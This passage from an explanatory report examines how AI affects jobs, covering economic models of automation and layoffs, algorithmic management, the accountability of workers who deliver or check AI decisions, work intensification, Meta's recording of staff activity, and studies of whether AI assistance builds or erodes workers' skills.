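Better AI does not always tighten the trap, although the paper's conclusion suggests that it does. If integration became so easy that *k* fell to $35, firms deciding jointly would also automate everything, and the gap between joint and separate decisions would disappear. Owners would be better off than before automation, but workers would be left with 30% of their former income. Firms' shared interest in restraint therefore protects workers only while full automation is too expensive for firms as a group.

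### When keeping staff pays only if other firms do

In the layoff trap, firms can use AI only to replace people. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) lets them choose between automation and augmentation. The title refers to an older theory of economic development, in which modern factories become profitable only if many open together, because the wages each one pays create customers for the others. Banerjee and Wang describe how layoffs could set off this process in reverse.

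A firm that rents AI by use pays less when orders fall, but it must pay its staff in slow months too. Automation is therefore safer in a small market. In a large one, a human team assisted by AI may earn more, because customers value work that someone has adapted to their needs, checked and taken responsibility for. Augmentation is the better choice when those extra earnings exceed the payroll that automation would save:

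*κM* > *dP*

Here *M* is the amount of customer demand in the local market, and *κ* is the extra profit that a human team earns on each dollar of it. *P* is the payroll of a full team, and *d* is the share of the team that automation would remove. (Banerjee and Wang write the team's size as *ℓ*, the letter that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for lost demand, and *P* avoids the clash.)

The size of a firm's market depends on whether other firms keep their staff, because those employees are also customers. In the paper's central illustration, a team costs $100, and the market is worth $261 if every firm keeps its staff, including $61 from workers' own spending. Keeping a human team earns a firm an extra 15 cents on each dollar of demand, or about $39. If every other firm automates and cuts 37.5% of its payroll, the market shrinks to about $238 and the extra earnings to less than $36. Automation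 would save the firm $37.50, so it should automate only if the others do.

With these numbers and a fixed wage, there are three cases:

- If automation would remove less than 35.9% of the team, keeping the team pays even when every other firm automates. All firms choose augmentation.
- If automation would remove more than 39.2% of the team, cutting pays even when every other firm keeps its staff. All firms automate.
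- Between those limits, each firm does best by following the majority, so the market can settle on either outcome. When automation would remove 37.5% of the team, the tipping point comes when about 52% of firms keep their staff.

In this middle range, a firm that can reorganise only occasionally may cut jobs because it expects others to, and if enough firms think the same way, the market shrinks as they feared. This problem is easier to solve than the layoff trap because it is in a firm's own interest to keep its staff if it trusts its rivals to keep theirs. Temporary support could therefore move the whole market to the better outcome.

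The middle range is narrow, though. It spans 3.3 percentage points in the central illustration and only 1.2 in the case where wages fall most as jobs disappear. The extra profit from a human team affects the decision much more. When that profit is 8 cents on the dollar and workers' spending matters less, firms automate once AI can remove about 19% of the team. When it is 20 cents and workers' spending matters more, they automate only above 63%. Banerjee and Wang chose these margins as illustrations and did not measure them. For most firms in the model, the decision depends less on what rivals do than on how much more customers will pay for work that involves a person. The call centre that trains its operators for difficult calls is trying to raise that premium, while better unsupervised AI lowers it.

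### Testing the assumptions

The layoff-trap example assumes that workers spend half of their income in the sector that dismisses them, far more than they spend on any ordinary industry's products. If they spent 2% of their income on insurance, each displaced worker would cost all insurers together $1.40. Even a monopoly insurer would then automate 68.6% of its tasks, rather than 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one sector understates the damage, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is a fair defence of the externality, but it undermines their prediction that dominant firms will show restraint, because almost no company receives enough of its own workers' spending for their lost wages to affect its decision.

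Both models also depend on where the saved money goes. In the worked example, a displaced worker loses $70 and the firm saves $70 before integration costs. If owners spent half of that gain in the sector, as workers would have done, total demand would not fall. The basic model assumes they spend none of it there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. They also show that owners' spending narrows the gap but does not close it once integration costs are included, because those costs use up most of the saving on the last tasks a firm automates. But integration costs are income for engineers and suppliers, whose spending the model leaves out.

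Banerjee and Wang reply that their result can hold even if owners spend some of their profits locally, as long as owners spend a smaller share than workers do. They have in mind a city whose firms have distant shareholders and rent AI from a distant supplier. Their argument is more convincing for a city like that than for a whole country, where more of the profits stay within the economy.

Lower prices are a more serious problem for the layoff trap argument. In the basic model, every firm still sells all its output, so weaker demand only lowers prices. People who still have an income can then buy the same goods for less. The paper adds up wages and profits in money and leaves out this gain, so it goes too far in calling the loss pure waste. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more than a worker. The extra output lowers prices, so it adds nothing to the sector's total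 revenue, but each firm still automates more, hoping to take sales from its rivals. They acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain, and that they have not shown that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

Re-employment could remove the problem. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their lost income instead of 30%, the lost demand in the example would fall from $35 to $10 per worker. The gap in automation between very many rivals and firms deciding jointly would narrow from 35 percentage points to 10. If workers recovered all their income, the gap would vanish. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Optimists expect new tasks to provide this re-employment. According to Fortune (2026), David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy"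 based on a logical error. His firm invests in AI companies, so it benefits if people believe him.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that displaced workers have usually had large, lasting earnings losses, and that there is little evidence yet that AI will be different. Both sides could be right, since the people who get the new tasks are often not the ones who lost the old ones. The location of the new jobs also matters. Banerjee and Wang accept that the effect can disappear if workers quickly find new jobs nearby, but workers who move away take their spending with them.

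The weakest assumption in the layoff trap is that every automated task ends a job. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI systems for business use, and that the firms spending the most per head drove the increase. This shows that employers can adopt AI without reducing their workforce. It does not establish that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI and may take business from rivals that shrink.

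Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis, because displacement has not reached the scale or speed needed for one. They suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, which would be hard to explain with ordinary theories of cost-cutting technology. By August 2026, when Ganz quoted their abstract, they had softened it to place the model in "a transitioning economy" and no longer called an automation tax the only remedy. The model explains well why concern for customers' incomes will not stop a firm from cutting jobs, but it is poor evidence that firms are already cutting too many.

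### Tax and investors

Taxes can make it profitable to replace workers with AI when the technology alone would not. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to automate work, citing a 2020 study that Acemoglu wrote with Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. Suppose a person and a program can each do a task for $50 before tax, and tax adds $12 to the cost of the person but only $2 to the cost of the program. The program is then $10 cheaper, so the firm would choose it even if it cost $9 more to run. This bias affects every decision to automate, but it matters most when the two options cost nearly the same. An employer that can use $30 of AI to do a task that costs $100 with a worker would have enough reason to automate even without the tax advantage.

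Investors can reward job cuts before anyone knows whether they have worked, because the lower wage bill is visible at once, while the harm from losing experienced staff may take years to appear. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its share price rose by roughly 20% the next day. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount. One jump in a share price is weak evidence of a general pattern, because investors respond to everything a company announces and to lower costs of any kind. But executives who own shares in their companies will have noticed it.

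### What developers build and what buyers expect

Employers can only use the tools that are on sale, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers' ideology leads them to build tools that replace people. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the highest goal of their field, and OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Developers who pursue that goal will tend to measure success by how much a system can do alone. Start-ups often build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell to them, so they have reason to take the same approach. Automation products are also ready to buy, while tools that make workers more capable may need years of investment.

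The same belief can influence customers. A manager who expects AI to match people at most work within a few years has little reason to spend those years training staff to use an AI assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AGI was close, but the expectation can discourage training whether or not it is correct.

Ideology is the least certain of these explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues say their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools is an "informal assessment", and they acknowledge other possible reasons for the neglect. Such tools may be less profitable, and workers may resist them if they have to learn new skills. Developers may also build automation mainly because customers want to cut costs. The Stanford survey found that start-ups paid little attention to workers' wishes, but either ideology or customer demand could explain this, so the finding doesn't show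 which matters more.

### Cutting workers' bargaining power

An employer may also automate to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this extra pay a rent. People often earn rents when a profitable product depends on what they know, because the firm would lose a lot if they left. Suppose a technician earns $120 for a task, while the best alternative job would pay $80 for the same time. A machine can do the task for $100. If the firm buys the machine, its owners gain $20 and the technician loses $40. Total output, net of costs, falls by $20, because the economy has used $100 of resources to free labour worth $80.

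Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo which found that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, and that this reduces workers' earnings. That research covers automation in general, so it shows that firms have this motive but not how often it explains their use of AI. A firm with this motive may also choose a less productive technology if it leaves more for shareholders, so higher profit need not mean higher productivity.

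AI gives employers further ways to reduce rents. A firm can train a model on recordings of its best employees at work, much as Taylor put machinists' knowledge into a slide rule, and then depend on those employees less. It can also use software to monitor staff closely. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers who can enforce effort through surveillance need generous pay less to encourage it.

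Conflict with workers can strengthen these motives. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report a study by Boshuo Li, Ni Huang and Wei Shi, which found that firms whose labour problems had attracted media attention invested specifically in AI automation rather than in other information technology. The firms may have wanted fewer disputes, lower wages or better publicity, so the result does not prove that they meant to weaken their workers. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the motive to be strongest where managers and unions are already hostile to each other. An AI assistant that lets mechanics repair rarer faults also makes them harder to replace, which an airline in a long dispute with its mechanics may see as a reason not to buy it.

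## How decisions, pace and blame shift once AI is built into a job

An airline that does buy an AI assistant for its mechanics must still decide whether they may ignore its recommendations and who answers for a failed repair. *From Tool to Agent*, the study that described accountability-authority asymmetry, examines how such arrangements work once people use a system every day. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people who used software that scheduled work or recommended decisions. They found AI in three roles. As an assistant, it supports a worker who makes the decision. As an arbiter, it makes a decision that a worker must explain to someone else. As a manager, it sets the course of action that the organisation expects workers to follow.

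Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these arrangements exist and how people cope with them, but not how common they are. The interviewees in each role also came mainly from one industry, so it is unclear whether loan officers feel powerless because of the AI's role or because of how banks work. The researchers did not interview the executives who chose the systems, the people who designed them, or the customers and patients affected.

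### The assistant: a worker who checks

In the hospitals, software might mark an abnormality on a scan, and the radiologist would decide what it was. Overruling the software is an ordinary part of the job, so the radiologist can reject the mark without asking anyone. The radiologist has authority over the diagnosis and is accountable for it, whether or not they accept the mark.

This arrangement works only for people who can judge the output. One radiologist wanted the software to warn users when it might perform badly, for example because the slices of a scan were too thick or the patient's data differed from its training data. The tools showed everyone the same display, although experts wanted a brief signal to test against their own opinion and trainees needed more of the reasoning. One young physician found the tools too opaque to learn from, and learned to use them only after she developed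 her own judgement in other ways.

Many other employers are giving generative AI a similar role. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, report on a study by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2023 and 2025, it followed more than twenty companies, most of them large and long established, in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property. The companies mainly used AI to tackle three problems:

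- **The bottleneck problem.** Skilled staff lose time to a growing pile of simple tasks. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, software drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit.
- **The cafeteria problem.** A document needs contributions from many experts, and staff traditionally found them by going to the cafeteria. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb wanted AI to draft applications for drug approval by predicting, from internal documents, what its experts would say. It hoped to prepare an application in three or four months, when the industry took about six.
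- **The learning curve problem.** Newcomers need a long time to master complex work. One insurer wanted software to answer its field agents' questions from manuals and regulations, so that junior agents would rely less on senior ones.

In each case, people moved from doing the work to supervisory control, which means watching, checking and correcting an automated process. Machinists went through the same change when computers began to run their milling machines. Some customer service staff now oversee chatbots' conversations with customers instead of talking to the customers themselves.

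AI can change a job less than it seems to. Before Mass General Brigham tried AI, it had experimented with sending recordings of patients' visits to an office abroad, where staff wrote the medical notes for doctors to approve. The doctors were already reviewing notes written by others, and the hospital wanted AI to take over the writing from those staff.

Jobs supervising automated systems vary greatly in quality. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace generally have interesting, well-paid but intense work. People who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill the posts. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging around generative AI, with job quality depending on how much the supervisor has to work out. Checking AI-written product descriptions for slips all day is tedious. Someone who assembles a drug application, however, must know what a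 regulator will accept, because a novice could not tell whether the AI's draft was reliable.

An employer can design the same job to require more judgement or less. A reviewer who is allowed to investigate why drafts go wrong and change the process has to use judgement, while one who can only accept or reject drafts soon needs little of it. Even skilled supervisors may become less skilled if they stop doing the work themselves.

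Most interviewees in the MIT study were managers, and Google helped fund the research. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies were trying to do than of how the new supervisory jobs feel to the people doing them.

### Why better AI can weaken checking

Reliable AI makes careful supervision harder to sustain. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, an American business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewers must put effort into reading output that is almost always right, so employers have to pay sharply more for consistent vigilance as the AI improves.

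A simplified example shows why. Suppose that checking an answer properly costs a reviewer $2 worth of effort and always reveals any error. The employer cannot see how carefully the reviewer reads, so it pays a bonus whenever the final answer turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus 90% of the time. Careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by only ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to justify $2 of effort. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least $200. In general:

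bonus ≥ *c*/*p*

Here *c* is the cost of a careful check and *p* is the AI's error rate. The employer pays this bonus on every case that ends well, so it pays $200 a case for a check that takes $2 of effort.

An employer that records which errors the reviewer corrects can spend less by paying $200 for each correction, an average of $2 a case. The reviewer is then paid once every hundred cases on average, and each error caught still costs the employer $200. If an uncaught error costs the firm less than that, the firm saves money by giving up careful review.

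Bastani and Cachon suggest that employers may make choices that look odd from outside, such as delaying the purchase of a better system, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. Checking an AI system's work takes less effort when the system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers know where to look.

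People also check carefully out of professional pride or concern for a patient, which the example leaves out. But neither pride nor a bonus gives a clerk more time. If a careful check takes ten minutes, a clerk can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift. A target of 240 leaves two minutes for each file, so the clerk can meet it only by passing most files after a glance. If every rejection also requires a written reason, approving files is the quickest way to clear the queue, and the employer still has a signature on every one.

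### The arbiter: a worker who explains

In the banks covered by *From Tool to Agent*, automated underwriting software approved or refused each loan application, and staff told the customer the decision. One banker pointed out that refused customers ask the person in front of them, rather than the system, for a reason.

Staff often could not tell customers why they had been refused a loan. One loan officer could only apologise when two friends in very similar situations applied and only one got a loan. Two branch managers had seen loans refused with seemingly no regard for the circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They had few ways to add that information to the file or change the result. The bankers wanted an explanation they could pass on, including what the customer might change to get a different answer.

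The system therefore held decision authority, the power to make the final decision, while the worker remained accountable for it to the customer. This is the clearest form of accountability-authority asymmetry. The problem predates AI, since bank staff have long had to deliver refusals decided at head office. However, a colleague at head office can hear an objection and reconsider, and the software offered little equivalent. The customer also loses, because the worker is best placed to notice an unusual case but can do little about it.

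An earlier version of this idea comes from research on accidents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone when people blame them for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases concerns a worker whose whole job was supervisory control. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and video showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly.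 Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic braking, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Both problems resulted from choices engineers had made long before the crash.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, shows how a handover from automation to people can go wrong. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which made the wings stall, or lose lift. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever they began to correct the mistake. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots do more monitoring than flying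 by hand.

French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover causes an accident, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The pilots did make fatal mistakes, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Operators don't always take the blame, either. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already spent months studying the cause when the story became public. Elish is describing public blame, mostly in the American press, rather than legal liability.

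A moral crumple zone appears after something has gone wrong, whereas the loan officer routinely has to defend the software's decisions, even when they are correct. The loan officer also has less control than the pilots, who could have saved the aircraft. The rushed claims clerk is closer to Elish's cases. Keeping such a reviewer in the process adds little safety while giving the employer someone to blame, which is a weakness of any law that merely requires a human to be present.

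### The manager: software that directs

Software can also direct work without giving formal orders. A recruiting director told the researchers that the team's decisions now started from the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed with it had to explain why. The director still had the right to choose somebody else, but the software had gained much of the real authority because only disagreement had to be justified.

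At a multinational chain, software assigned staff to stations, and someone came in to check that they followed the assignments. One crew member said they would comply for a while and then go back to their own arrangement. A supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that anyone who ignores the schedule disrupts the work of everyone who depends on it.

The crew member objected to a pattern. Three people worked from 4.30 until noon, yet the same one was always assigned to the bar. The crew member suspected that the software favoured faster workers but could not find out. Contesting one shift would have achieved little, because any unfairness lay in weeks of assignments, and staff could not see how these were decided. Workers used to raise such matters with a manager, and the crew member missed that contact. A financial firm in the MIT study had a similar concern, that AI seemed to be reducing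 collaboration between colleagues. When staff no longer look for an expert in the cafeteria, they also have fewer chances to learn from one.

#### From data to sanction

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, time, monitor or rate people's work. A call centre might link its parts as follows:

1. **Data.** The software records how long each call lasts and when the operator takes a break. It may also analyse the tone of the conversation.
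2. **Target.** It uses past calls to set a standard, such as an average of seven minutes a call.
3. **Score.** It compares each operator's average with the target and ranks the team.
4. **Consequence.** Operators with good scores receive a bonus or their choice of shifts. Those with poor scores receive a warning or fewer hours.

A series of reasonable decisions can still produce an unfair result. Suppose an operator takes 30 simple calls that last five minutes each and 10 difficult ones that last twelve. The average is 6.75 minutes, which meets the target. The company then installs a chatbot that handles 20 of the simple calls. The operator's remaining calls average 8.5 minutes, so the operator now misses the target despite working as fast as before. A supervisor who knew the team might see why, but automated software would issue a warning anyway unless somebody had adjusted the target.

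In the column *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored*, industry analyst Jacobs (2026) calls a worker in this position a "human exception queue". Easy calls used to give staff some breathing room. Once software takes those calls, staff deal with conflict and confusion all day while dashboards and automated scoring measure them more closely. Jacobs offers opinion rather than data and grants that some of these tools help staff, but the example shows how the problem can arise without anyone intending it.

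#### How many firms use it

The broadest evidence on employers' use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers comes from a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one such tool. The average across the four European countries was 79%, ranging from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, while the figure for Japan was 40%.

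The survey behind these figures counted tools that merely collect data about workers, and many of the tools need not use AI, so an electronic record of working hours could qualify. The figures therefore do not mean that AI supervises nine in ten American workers. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool on the survey's list. In Europe, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% to evaluate them, so many firms that use software to monitor workers do not use it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to penalise poor performance and 23% to reward good performance.

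Sixty per cent of the managers surveyed said the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and more autonomy in making them. In the full report on the survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) add that managers often felt more satisfied with their own jobs. The survey did not ask staff, who may well have less control over the schedule when a tool gives their manager more.

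Supervisors closer to the shop floor may not share the benefit. Research cited in *From Tool to Agent* found that frontline supervisors had to answer for the results of algorithmic management that they could neither fully understand nor contest.

Even managers who used the tools had doubts about them. In the OECD survey, 28% of these managers said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% said workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. Managers have little reason to exaggerate these problems, although their answers do not measure injury or stress.

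Workers may not know that they have something to object to. In a survey reported in *Algorithmic management*, by the trade union federation UNI Europa, 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace used algorithmic management tools. Most respondents worked in information technology and telecommunications, where people might be expected to notice such tools.

### Faster work that nobody ordered

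Workers can also speed up without a target or a score. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports that at an American technology company with about 200 employees, those who used generative AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. The researchers observed staff on site two days a week between April and December 2025 and interviewed about forty people, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

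Ranganathan and Ye, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), describe people writing code by hand while AI produced another version, or running several AI agents at once. Staff also revived tasks they had long postponed, because the AI could work on them in the background. They felt they had a "partner" helping them through their workload. Willison recognised the effect and called the extra productivity exhausting. Ranganathan and Ye found that a surge in output came with mental fatigue and unsustainable hours.

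The study covers one firm in an industry that adopted AI early, and because it was observational, it cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed there over the eight months. But it shows that time saved on a task does not always become free time, even when no manager fills it with more work.

It is harder to say whether these employees lost agency. They chose the extra tasks themselves, and some could do work they couldn't do before. The answer depends on whether they can slow down again. Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, describes an "efficiency trap" in which managers notice the faster output and raise their expectations to match. If a report that used to take five days now takes three, the deadline moves to three, and the writer can no longer spend the other two days checking the AI's work. Walther's essay has little evidence of its own on how often this happens,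 but it would happen automatically in a call centre that bases its targets on recent performance.

### Recording staff to train their assistants

Employers can also use the data they collect about work to train a system to do that work. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help build AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). The tracking software ran on a list of work-related applications and websites and took occasional screenshots. A spokesperson said Meta would not use the data to assess performance.

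Taylor needed twenty-six years of experiments to put machinists' knowledge into a slide rule. Meta's staff could contribute theirs "simply by doing their daily work", according to an internal memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). In another memo, reported in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described the intended result as agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta was thus asking staff to help turn their own jobs into supervisory ones.

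Employees initially could not opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to scrap the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the data would help build their replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes when they handled something sensitive.

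The petition alone won a half-hour pause. Meta suspended the programme over a security failure, after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. It had not cancelled the programme by September 2026, but it indicated that participation would be optional if recording resumed. Workers' collective pressure may have helped to secure that opt-out.

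The case is weaker evidence of the capture of expertise than Taylor's experiments are. Meta said its models needed to learn how people use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which are not specialist skills. But a record of everything an engineer types at work could reveal how that engineer solves problems, and Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it. Employees cannot bargain over the value of a recording if they don't know what it captures.

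### When software widens workers' choices

AI can also give workers more room to decide, particularly when they choose how to use it. Armstrong and Shah found many companies that gave staff a general AI tool and let them work out what it was good for. At one large insurer, thousands of employees began using such a tool after a ten-minute tutorial. Unlike the loan officers, they could ignore it when they did not trust it. But the company decided which proposed uses to develop into live applications, selecting about thirty of more than 300.

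Some tools meant people no longer had to wait for others. A mechanical engineer at a manufacturer had tried to learn to program electronics from online forums, where other users were rude and belittling. The engineer made better progress with an AI coding assistant. At a retailer, shop staff could look up answers for customers without fetching a manager. Property brokers at another firm could search its market data in ordinary language, where previously they had to ask a technical team for the figures.

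The brokers' case also suggests that workers are more likely to get tools of this kind when the firm has reason to fear losing them. Brokers can move to a competitor and take their client relationships with them, so the firm made a point of giving them better resources. Their advantage came from what Hirschman called exit, the option to leave, and the crew member who wondered about the bar had no such advantage.

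Software might also be fairer than a supervisor who gives the best shifts to friends. The OECD notes that it could make decisions more consistent and objective, and American managers commonly believed that it reduced bias. Managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The managers' opinions are weak evidence, since their own bias is in question. A fixed rule does stop a supervisor from deciding on a whim, but workers can tell this only if they know the rule. The crew member could not challenge an unexplained algorithm any more easily than a supervisor's unexplained favouritism.

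Some evidence suggests that workers and employers can agree on better versions of these tools. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and members of works councils (which represent employees within a firm) discussed the design of a new technology. They agreed on designs that they believed would improve workers' jobs and keep the productivity gains, although none of them had to meet targets set by the finished product.

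## Whether AI assistance leaves workers more capable

The property brokers who could search their firm's market data in ordinary language became more capable in one sense, because they could get figures they used to wait for. They might still have been unable to write a database query if the software failed, and they may not have felt more in control of their work. People who describe AI as augmentation often treat these outcomes as the same, although a worker can gain one and lose another.

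Employers mainly notice how well people work with AI, since that determines output. Workers' ability to do the job without it affects whether they can catch its mistakes and how much they have to offer another employer. How capable and free they feel affects whether they persist with difficult work and stay in the job.

Psychologists often study these feelings with self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting by choice, for reasons one accepts. Competence is the sense of being effective and able to master challenges. Relatedness is the sense of being connected to other people. Work that meets these needs tends to produce intrinsic motivation, the desire to do a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. *You Don't Have To Use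 What The AI Suggests* (Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok, 2026), whose title describes autonomy well, applied the theory to focus groups of knowledge workers.

Workers can feel more autonomous or competent than they are. A nurse who agrees with a hospital's protocol may feel autonomous while following it, even though she had no say in writing it. A programmer may feel competent because the code runs but be unable to explain why it does.

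### Doing more with the tool

The best-known early evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, published in 2025 with data from several years earlier, economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access to the assistant helped agents resolve about 15% more problems per hour on average. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, put the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

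This is the levelling of expertise that the senior mechanics had reason to dislike. The employer did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so the comparison between early and late users is weaker than an experiment. The comparison also covers only one company and an early model. But even a perfect experiment would measure only what agents and software achieve together, so an agent who had to read every answer off a screen could show the same rise in output.

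More recent tools make the difference between output and skill easier to see. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for 28 months to see what changed when people began using Claude Code. This AI agent can edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. In the month developers adopted it, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. The increase was largest among those who had previously worked in few languages.

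Quispe and Xu call this "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A programmer who knows only Python can now deliver a project in Rust, another language, by telling the agent what to build and checking the result, without necessarily learning to write Rust. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers left out every contribution that listed Claude as co-author. This might suggest some learning, but the remaining code could include help from chatbots, which were available throughout the period. Quispe and Xu also do not treat the whole increase as an effect of the tool, because someone who has already decided to start a project in Rust may install Claude Code for that reason.

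*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Liu and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a small field experiment, found a different kind of gain. It studied 11 teaching assistants who marked the work of 88 students on a university machine-learning course. Written feedback was valuable to the students, but the teaching assistants didn't have to provide it. After they had graded a submission, the software gave them draft feedback for some submissions, chosen at random, and nothing for the rest.

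The teaching assistants gave feedback more often when they had an AI draft, but the feedback stage took longer overall. In interviews, they said that having something to edit made it easier to start. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few assistants, all on a single course. Unlike most cases of workplace AI, the arrangement left the employer no spare hours to turn into job cuts, and it benefited students who would otherwise have received a grade with no explanation.

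### What people can do without it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them with something new. More than half of the 52 participants had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

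The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. The scores differed most on debugging (finding and fixing errors), the skill people most need when they supervise code that AI has written. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one.

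The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and found six patterns:

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
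| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those who worked without it, or better. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so the effort that mattered was mental. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been curious people who would have learned well anyway.

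The main objection to the trial is that it lasted about an hour. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as possible, so nobody had much reason to remember Trio, a library they might never use again. An employee who needed it every week might go back and learn it properly. The researchers also didn't compare the assistant with a helpful colleague, who might have given the answer just as readily. They expect agents that do more of the work to reduce learning further, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

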